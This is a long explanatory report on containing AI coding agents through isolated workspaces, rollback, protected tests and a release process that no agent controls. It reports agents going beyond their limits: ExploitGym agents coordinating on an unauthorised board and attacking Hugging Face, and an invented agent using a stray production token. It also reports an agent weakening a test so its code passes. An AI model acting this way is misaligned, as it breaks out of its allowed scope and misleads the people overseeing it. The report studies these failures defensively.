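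This order is based on what each measure separates, because nobody seems to have tested the measures against each other. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, including five on isolation and six on access control. None of those eleven compares isolation with access control on a common benchmark, so we can't say which stops more of the same attacks. Rashidi does note that isolation has the advantage of limiting the damage from an action, whatever caused it.

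Separating environments does not give a developer more time to review. After separating everything, the blogger still runs only four or five agents at once, because one person cannot follow more than that closely enough to redirect them.

### Full copies and shared baselines

Dresher's setup gives every agent a full copy of the application, including its database, cache and message queue. His scripts find free ports for each copy, so four agents could work at once on one computer. Full copies get expensive as applications grow. With an application made up of 30 services, 50 agents would need 1,500 services running.

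A cheaper design keeps one complete copy running as a baseline and starts only the services that an agent has changed. Suppose an agent has changed the payment service:

1. The agent's version of the payment service starts next to the baseline's version.
2. Each test request carries a label that identifies the agent.
3. Every service passes the label on with its own requests. A router sends a labelled request to the agent's version of a service if there is one, and to the baseline otherwise.

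If each agent changes one service, the shop runs 80 services instead of 1,500. Each agent's tests also run against the same versions of the other 29 services that everyone else uses.

The design depends on every service passing on the label. If the job queue drops it, the baseline's payment service handles the job, and the agent's test runs the baseline's code instead of its own. Isolating data is harder still. Unless the agent's payment service has its own database, its test payments go into the common one, where they will show up in other agents' tests. An agent that crashes or corrupts the baseline stops work for everyone using it.

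A shared baseline therefore suits changes to a service's logic when the service stores nothing or has its own database. An agent changing a database's structure should have a full copy, or at least its own copy of every service that uses that database.

### Checkpoints and rollback

Isolation confines a mistake to one agent's workspace. The agent can then recover by rolling back to a checkpoint, which is a saved state of that workspace. Rashidi's survey includes two papers on making checkpoints and rollback practical for agents, and a third under a different heading.

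Undoing file changes with Git leaves out the programs that were running. After a rollback of files alone, a program may still hold in memory the contents of a file that no longer exists. The program and the files have to go back together. Dong and colleagues compared the cost of several methods:

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | What it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | Files |
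| Saving a container and restarting it | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | Files |
| Basic snapshot of a microVM | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | Running programs |
| E2B, a sandbox platform | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Both |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Both |

DeltaBox takes advantage of how little changes from one step to the next. In the sessions Dong and colleagues measured, an average step changed about 0.005% of the stored files and 12% of the memory. DeltaBox freezes the current files as a layer and adds an empty layer on top for new changes, so rolling back only requires switching layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the running program and starts a new copy from that.

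Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds on average, which doesn't delay the agent because it is already waiting for the model's reply. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 if the frozen program is no longer in memory. Rashidi's survey gives "single-digit milliseconds" for both, which is right only for restoring.

Saving and restoring took 1% to 2% of the total time on DeltaBox and 39% to 51% on the other systems. The comparison replays recorded sessions, so it measures the speed of saving and restoring, not whether agents finish more tasks. The gain matters mainly for agents that try many approaches and often return to earlier states, as they do in search and training. A one-second rollback is fast enough for a developer's agent that needs one twice a day.

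A rollback also depends on somebody noticing the damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 40% of the cases where it was known whether people could recover from the harm, they could not. People post about bad losses more than small ones, so these percentages describe the reports and not agents in general.

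YoloFS is a file system that shows the agent what each command changed, takes snapshots along the way, and keeps all changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the harmful change looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject it. With only 11 tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 39% to 94%. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but they interrupted the user less often with it.

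*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that takes a snapshot before any command that might change something and restores it if the command fails. All 20 attempted rollbacks worked, though a sample that small is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The time for an installation rose from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, which is an increase of 39%, not the 14.5% the paper claims.

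The more serious limit is that the system rolls back only when a command ends with an error. A command that deletes the wrong folder usually ends without one, so unless the command is on the blocklist, the system keeps the result and discards the snapshot.

Yan also concedes that a file snapshot can't undo a request to an outside service. Yan proposes pairing each such action with one that reverses it, so that a rollback also shuts down any server the agent started. Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending an email, leaking a key or deleting a database that has no backup. Checkpoints work well inside the agent's own workspace, but shared services need their own backups.

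### A worked example with fifty agents

The numbers in this example are invented. Fifty agents make a total of 500 runs a day, and each run has a 0.001 chance of a destructive error, one that wipes out the environment the agent is working in. That gives an average of 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 errors a day. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%.

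The loss depends on what each error destroys. The table measures it in agent-workspaces, so an error that destroys a workspace shared by all fifty agents counts as fifty.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Average loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| All agents in one workspace | 0.5 × 50 | 25 |
| A separate workspace for each | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| Separate workspaces, but 5% of errors reach a component that all depend on | 0.5 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50) | about 1.7 |

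The agents make the same number of mistakes in all three rows, but full separation reduces the average loss by a factor of 50. In the last row, one error in twenty reaches the shared component, and those errors cause 1.25 of the 1.7, almost three-quarters of the loss.

A model that makes half as many errors would reduce the loss from 1.7 to about 0.9, but the team could reduce it further, to about 0.7, by closing most of the routes to the shared component so that only 1% of errors reach it. The shared component also matters more as the team adds agents, because there are more errors and each one that gets through affects more agents. Doubling the number of agents to a hundred, with a thousand runs a day, more than triples the average loss, to about 6.

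The example treats all workspaces as equally valuable and assumes somebody repairs each one before the next error. If the shared component were the live orders database, losing it would do far more harm than losing fifty test copies.

It also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for agents running the same model, because they read the same instructions and documentation and tend to misread them in the same way. Suppose instead that errors occur on only one day in 100, when a model update or a misleading line in a shared instruction file raises the chance of a destructive error to one run in ten. The long-run average is still 0.5 errors a day.

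If errors are independent, a day with five or more errors would come about once in 6,000 days. If the agents share a fault, a day with about fifty errors comes once in a hundred days. On that day, about 33 of the 50 agents would lose their workspaces, even though the workspaces are separate. The chance that at least one error reaches the shared component would be 92%, compared with 2.5% on any day with independent errors. The team would then have to restore everything at once, probably with agents that still have the same fault. A sensible precaution is to try a new model or instruction file on a few agents before giving it to all of them.

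### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The test launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox and meant to have no contact with the others and no access to the internet. The agents shared a model, a set of tasks that many of them could not complete, and a service meant only to supply software packages.

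METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July 2026. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

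The separation failed at the internal package repository, from which every sandbox could install software. METR understands that the repository's makers had not designed it to keep users' activity separate. It also had internet access so that it could download packages. It therefore connected the agents to each other and, once they had misused it, to the internet. SLSA's rule on build caches addresses the same weakness.

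By 4 July, heavy use by agents had already made the repository unstable and caused an outage. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which also erased an earlier message board, and the evaluations resumed. Another team had seen agents leaving messages and using the internet in late May, but the people leading the July response did not know how significant that was, and they treated a case of spread as interference. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began.

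The incident also shows that agents' errors can be far from independent. Before July, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. As with the impossible coding tests, agents that had no honest way to succeed looked for another way, and here they could also share what they found. METR reports that one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and that the attack seems to have been meant to reveal how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would reject the answers they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

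METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the models. It had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, so the counts are approximate. The counts are also weak evidence of how often ordinary coding agents would do this, because they come from a hacking test with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI says it is building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access, tightening control over who and what can use its models' weights, and spending much more computing power on monitoring the models' written reasoning. It also locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds network and access protections across all its research systems, regular automated security tests, and a central incident-response process, which addresses the failure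 to connect May's warning with July's outage. METR did not assess these measures, because they were outside the scope of its investigation.

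## The three-environment arrangement at the end of 2026

Separate workspaces keep agents from damaging each other's work, and independent tests show whether a change is acceptable. The full arrangement adds a release process that no agent controls. Companies have built it piece by piece and differ in the details, so this table combines their versions, using the online shop as the example.

| | Experimental environment | Verification environment | Production environment |
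|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Agents try things and produce proposals | Automated jobs build and test each proposal | The shop serves its customers |
| Who controls it | The developer who starts the agent, within limits an administrator sets | Whoever maintains the protected tests and build rules | Whoever is responsible for the live service |
| Data | Invented or masked orders | A masked copy of the live database, plus invented awkward cases | Real orders, customers and payments |
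| Credentials | A token for one branch and a login to the agent's own test database | Read access to the code and the tests; a separate recording job has the signing key | Live keys, available only to the running services and the release job |
| Network access | The code host, the package registry, the model service and test services | A store of approved packages during the build, and nothing outside during the tests | Whatever the shop needs to operate, with no connections from the other two environments |
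| Lifetime | Hours or days, one for each task | Minutes, new for each run | Permanent |
| Who may write to it | The agent and its developer | Automated jobs working from a named commit; maintainers change the tests | The running shop and the release job; a named person in an emergency |

One person can control all three environments if each has its own accounts. An agent can suggest new protected tests, but only a person can accept them.

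### The promotion rules

Only a commit moves from the experimental environment to the next one, so nothing the agent set up by hand can make faulty code appear to work there. A commit is also a fixed set of files that people and programs can inspect before anything runs. Moving only commits limits damage too. In a sample project for coding agents, AWS gives each task its own session and confines the effects of a mistake to "one branch in one repository".

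Only the package that passed the tests may enter production, and the release job identifies it by its hash. Rebuilding from the same commit could produce a different package, for example because a library has released a new version since the test. The verification environment therefore builds the package once, stores it and computes its hash before any test starts. The tests run on another machine against a copy, so the code under test can't alter the stored package.

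In the Agentic AI Lens, a catalogue of practices for building agent systems, AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* recommends labelling each set of artifacts with the number of the run that produced it. The label helps people trace a package but, unlike the hash, doesn't prove that the file is the one that passed.

A post on the Databricks Community site recommends that companies deploying agents as products instead move the recipe from development to staging to production and rebuild the package from it in each, because every environment has its own data catalogue. The shop would then have to repeat its tests on every build. It can avoid this by leaving addresses and passwords out of the package and supplying them when the program starts, as Replit does with the database address.

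The release job runs under a deployment identity, an account that no agent can use. The job receives an artifact's hash, looks up the signed result from the verification environment, and refuses to release any artifact without a passing result. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* describes a way to enforce a similar separation. Each type of agent has its own role, and an organisation-wide rule stops anything tagged as an agent from taking on a human operator's role. A company could write the same kind of rule for the deployment role.

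Anthropic teaches a looser practice. In its course lesson *CI/CD integration and deployment*, Claude runs inside the release pipeline with scoped credentials and access to deployment tools. This is compatible with a separate deployment identity if the tool only lets the agent request the release of a particular hash and the release job still checks the record. If the tool accepts any package, the agent can deploy any code, even without access to the key.

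Backups need credentials that neither the agents nor the release job can use. PocketOS and Grigorev both lost access to their backups when they lost their databases. The release job may trigger a backup before it changes the database, but a separate service makes the copy, and only that service can delete it.

Production data may return to the other environments only in masked or synthetic form. Masking replaces names, addresses and other identifying values in real records, while synthetic records are invented. An agent can leak anything it can read, and it has the most freedom in the experimental environment. The masking program has to run in the production environment so that the original records never leave it. Free text is the hardest to mask. A delivery note may contain a phone number that the program misses, or a sentence that an agent mistakes for an instruction, so it is safer to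 replace such notes completely.

### One migration with four faults

The shop's orders table has a column for the total refunded on each order. The developer asks an agent to create a separate refunds table with one row per refund. The four faults and the numbers in this example are invented.

The agent starts in the experimental environment, where its login to the test database fails. It searches the project and finds a token for the shop's production cloud account in an old deployment script. Like the agent at PocketOS, it tries to use the token. The egress rule blocks the request because the cloud provider's control service is not on the list of approved addresses. If the experiments also needed that service, a proxy would have to check which account each request was for. The developer revokes the token anyway, because it is now in the session log and has been sent to the company that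 runs the model.

The agent then writes the migration and the new refund code. An existing test checks that the shop refuses a $120 refund on a $100 order. The new code allows the refund, so the agent changes the amount in the test to $90 and removes the expected refusal. All tests now pass in the agent's workspace, but the protected version of the test fails in the verification environment. The agent then adds a check to the code that rejects any refund larger than the price of the order.

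Next, the verification environment runs the migration on a masked copy of the live database. The copy has refunds on 12,400 orders, but the new table has only 9,300 rows. The migration matched each refund to a customer account, so it missed the 3,100 orders from guests without accounts. It then deleted the old column, which held the only record of those refunds. The agent's small test database had no guest orders, so the fault could not appear there. A protected check compares the number and total of the refunds before and after the migration, finds the difference and rejects the commit. The agent corrects the migration and, at the developer's request, leaves the old column in place for now.

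This version passes every test but contains a logic error, which the agent introduced when it repaired the refund check. The old code compared each refund with the amount left to refund. The new code compares it with the full price, so a customer who has already received $70 back on a $100 order can get another $70. No test tries a second refund on the same order. A reviewer might notice the error, but the new check looks sensible on its own. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, a set of recommended controls for coding agents, warns that reviewers can miss wrong code if it passes the automated checks.

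The faulty version therefore enters production, but a staged release initially limits it to 5% of orders. The old version handles the rest. Suppose the error would cause 20 wrong refunds a day if every order went through the new version. At 5%, it would cause about one a day. The chance of at least one on the first day is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If one occurred, a nightly comparison of refunds with payments would reveal the problem.

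If the error caused only two wrong refunds a day at full scale, the chance of seeing one on the first day would be about 10%. The shop would probably release the new version to everyone before anyone noticed the error. So a small first stage limits the damage from a fault but is unlikely to reveal a rare one.

To roll back, the shop sends all orders to the old version again. This works only if the old version can still use the database, which is why the developer kept the old column. The first release creates the refunds table and copies the data into it, and the new code records each refund in both the table and the old column. A scheduled job copies over any refunds that the old version makes in the meantime. Another release deletes the old column a few weeks later, once the new code has proved reliable. The rollback stops further wrong refunds, but it can't recover the money already paid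 out.

AWS recommends automatic rollback within minutes when quality measurements cross a set threshold. It also recommends triggering a rollback on purpose beforehand, because an untested procedure may not work. But an automatic rollback can't start until a measurement shows the problem. The shop's nightly comparison could take a day to show the error, so the shop would need to compare refunds with payments continuously to react within minutes.

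| Fault | What stops it | What remains if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stray production token | Egress control around the experimental environment | Backups the token can't delete |
| Altered test | Protected tests in the verification environment | A reviewer who notices the changed test |
| Migration that destroys data | A protected check on a masked copy of the live database | The backup made before the release |
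| Logic error that no test covers | Nothing before production | Staged release and rollback, which only limit the damage |

### Comparison with published guidance

The broadest official guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which Australia's cyber security centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May.

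The agencies agree with much of the arrangement. They recommend dividing systems to limit how far damage can spread, keeping high-risk agents in separate domains, and denying agents write access to logs. They say credentials should expire when the job is complete, and privileged actions should require new ones. A person should approve any action where a mistake would be serious, such as deleting critical records, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. In one of their examples, an insider asks an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

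The agencies also want organisations to test agents in a sandbox before production. The sandbox test checks how the agent behaves, whereas the shop's verification environment is for testing the code the agent wrote. For software development in general, the agencies refer readers to NIST's framework and SLSA. They don't describe a three-environment scheme or a deployment identity, and they don't make any recommendation about backups.

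The agencies are also stricter than the arrangement in saying that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Changing the code that pays refunds hardly fits that description. A company that lets agents do such work is counting on independent checks and a controlled release to make it safe enough, and the agencies don't endorse that approach. Until the field matures, they want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

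AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* comes close to describing a separate verification environment. It recommends a test environment with its own credentials, stored data and network limits. This environment has to be enough like production to give valid results, but separate enough that a simulated attack can't affect anything real. However, it is for security tests of agents, and AWS rates the risk of doing without it as medium, below the high risk it assigns to not separating agent and human identities.

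AWS's *Appendix A* lists the Lens's recommended practices, and no practice title under operations or security mentions a separate environment for checking agent-written code. This is probably because the Lens is mainly for companies that build and run agents.

AWS's separate recommendations for coding agents fit better. Agents work in sandboxes and cannot push changes directly to protected branches. Automated scans check every change, starting with a search for secrets, which takes little effort and would have found the shop's old token. People approve a change after the scans and again before production. The agent that wrote the code should not review it. Where practical, the reviewer should be a different model, since two sessions of the same model can miss the same problems.

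But AWS does not require the tests to come from a place where the agent cannot write. It treats disabling an unreliable test as exceeding the agent's task, and relies on a written specification and a review of the changes to catch it. In the shop's example, a reviewer would have had to notice that $120 had become $90.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a much more specific design. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents automatically inside GitHub Actions, for instance to suggest documentation fixes or new tests. Everything in an ordinary Actions job shares the same privileges, so an agent there could read secrets and contact any address. GitHub assumes that agents will try to do things they shouldn't, and separates them from the rest of the job:

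1. The agent runs in its own container, and its internet traffic goes through a firewall.
2. The key for the language model is in a proxy, and the keys for outside tools are in a gateway. The agent has neither.
3. The agent can use the compilers and other programs on the machine, but most of the file system is read-only and some folders appear empty.
4. It can read from GitHub while it works. Anything it wants to write, such as a comment or a pull request, waits in a buffer.
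5. After the agent exits, automated checks remove secrets and unwanted content, and reject any type of action that the workflow's author did not allow. The author can also set a maximum, such as three pull requests per run.

GitHub records activity at each of these boundaries so people can reconstruct what happened. Its *Security Architecture* documentation assumes that an attacker may take complete control of a component and use every privilege it has.

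Of the three environments, this design provides the experimental one, with a strict promotion step. It follows the same principle that an agent may only propose changes, but it is slightly more permissive because comments and issues can leave the environment as well as commits. The automated checks do not determine whether the code works, so a pull request containing the altered refund test could pass them. The repository's own tests and reviewers would have to find that fault. The design doesn't cover releases to production.

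### Fidelity, cost and access to live systems

A common objection is that a test environment never behaves quite like production. *Simulation Environments for Agent Testing*, a tianpan.co blog post, is about testing agents, but its example applies equally to the code they write. An agent passes all 47 of its tests, but production data includes a customer note with profanity, an attachment count of zero, and a date from before the system's launch, none of which the tests cover. Making the test environment more realistic also makes it slower to run and harder to reset. If the tests take 45 minutes and the team releases several times a day, people will start to skip them.

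The blog post recommends keeping tests fast and simple, and building accurate imitations only for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or taking a payment. It estimates that most agents have three to six tools of this kind. Realistic testing then happens through a release to 1% of real traffic. The post includes no measurements, but its approach fits the three environments well. The shop can use an imitation of its payment service in verification and test the remaining differences from production during the staged release.

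With 20 wrong refunds a day at full scale, a 1% staged release would have only about an 18% chance of producing at least one on the first day, and any it did produce would involve a real customer's money. The masked copy of the live database is therefore worth its cost for migrations, where a single error can affect thousands of records.

Copies cost money, but they needn't be full-sized or permanent. AWS's *Agent lifecycle and deployment processes* lists identical scaling in every environment as a mistake, because it either wastes money in development or slows production when traffic rises. The experimental environment can use a small database and no spare servers. A verification environment may have to be larger, but if it runs 20 times a day for 12 minutes each time, it is in use for only four hours, a sixth of the running time of a permanent copy. A team that finds the 12-minute wait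 too long can run the slowest checks only on changes that affect the database or payments.

Agents that diagnose live faults are harder to keep out of production, because some faults appear only under real traffic or with one customer's data, and an agent confined to copies may never reproduce them. In most cases the agent can work from logs, measurements and a read-only copy of the database. When it needs more, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends temporary credentials and extra access only when the agent needs it. The shop could give a diagnostic agent read access to one table for 30 minutes and record every query.

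Read access still carries risks, because real customer records would go to the model and a log may contain a prompt injection. AWS advises keeping the agent that reads untrusted content separate from the one that directs trusted actions. So the diagnostic agent should report its findings to a person, and a coding agent in the experimental environment should prepare the repair. In an emergency, a person may have to run a command in production before the normal checks finish. The Lens's practices include written procedures for emergency access, and it rates the risk of not having them as high.

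### One environment with graded permissions

An alternative is to keep the agent in one environment and vary what it may do there. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on harnesses, describes such a system as a loop of planning, execution and verification. The agent states what it intends to change and what could go wrong. The harness carries out the steps in a sandbox, with permissions that depend on each step's risk, then checks the result with compilers, tests and other repeatable tools. If a check fails, the agent tries again, and if an action crosses a safety boundary, the harness asks a person.

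This lets the agent test against the same system it is changing, so there are fewer differences between environments and fewer copies to maintain. The agent also doesn't have to wait for a separate machine to find a fault. The harness can allow harmless actions immediately, so people can concentrate on the few that matter. Fu and colleagues want the loop to end when the required checks pass, regardless of how the model rates its own work, and the same principle applies in the verification environment.

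The weakness is that so much depends on the permission decision, and a harmless-looking command can be destructive, as with the Prisma comparison that emptied a live database. Asking a person more often doesn't solve this. NVIDIA recommends separate approval for every action that would otherwise break the sandbox's rules, because a single approval is not adequate for repeated runs. That is sound advice if exceptions are rare, but if they are frequent, users soon approve them without reading, as Anthropic's paid testers did.

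Roles, like permissions, need to be enforced. Pack, a Salesforce engineer, argues for "separation between doing, checking, accepting, and merging" in *The Agent Coding Maturity Curve*, his account of how teams adopt coding agents. He assigns these jobs to different agents, which helps catch honest mistakes. But if all the agents use the same credentials, the agent that writes the code can still change the tests and merge the result.

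Fu and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. For an agent that improves the harness, they recommend testing its changes in an isolated environment against a fixed set of tests, and having a person approve any change to permissions, network access, credentials or deployment. These safeguards closely resemble the verification environment and its promotion rules, but the survey applies them to the harness, not to all code.

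Graded permissions and separate environments differ mostly in how they are enforced. Graded permissions can give much of the same protection as separate environments if each permission level has its own credentials and a system outside the agent's control enforces them. If the levels exist only as settings in a harness that runs with broad credentials, one wrong decision can damage everything those credentials cover. Graded permissions work best inside the experimental environment, where they reduce interruptions and a wrong decision can damage at most one workspace. The survey does not compare the two approaches in an experiment, so this is a judgment based on how they fail.

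### The least version for one developer

A small team can't maintain three complete copies of everything, and it doesn't need to. The essential parts are separate credentials and a check that the agent can't change. One developer running the shop could set it up like this:

1. The agent works in a container or virtual machine, which can be on the laptop. It has its own full copy of the code, a small database with invented orders, a short list of approved network addresses and no production credentials.
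2. The agent has its own account at the code host and can write only to its own branches. If it used the developer's account, the host could not tell them apart, and the agent could approve its own changes.
3. A hosted build service tests each proposed change on a new machine. The tests and build rules come from the main branch, which the agent's account can't change.
4. The live shop runs in a separate cloud account. The build service has the deployment key but makes it available only to the release job, and only after the developer approves the release from outside the agent's container.
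5. A nightly backup goes to another provider, using a key that can add files but not delete or overwrite them. The developer restores a backup once a month to check that it works.

This version has no masked copy of the live database. Unless the developer thought to invent guest orders, the migration that lost 3,100 refunds would pass, and the developer would have to recover the refunds from the backup. A staged release also does little for a shop with 20 orders a day, because 5% of them is one order. The developer can instead keep the previous package, practise switching back to it, and watch the shop closely after each release.

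AWS recommends that teams start with written security instructions and specifications, which it describes as having the highest impact for the lowest effort. These may be the best way to reduce the number of flaws in new code. To limit the worst damage, though, the developer should first remove production credentials from the agent's workspace and move the backups out of its reach. Both measures still work when an agent ignores its instructions, as several did in the incidents of 2025 and 2026.
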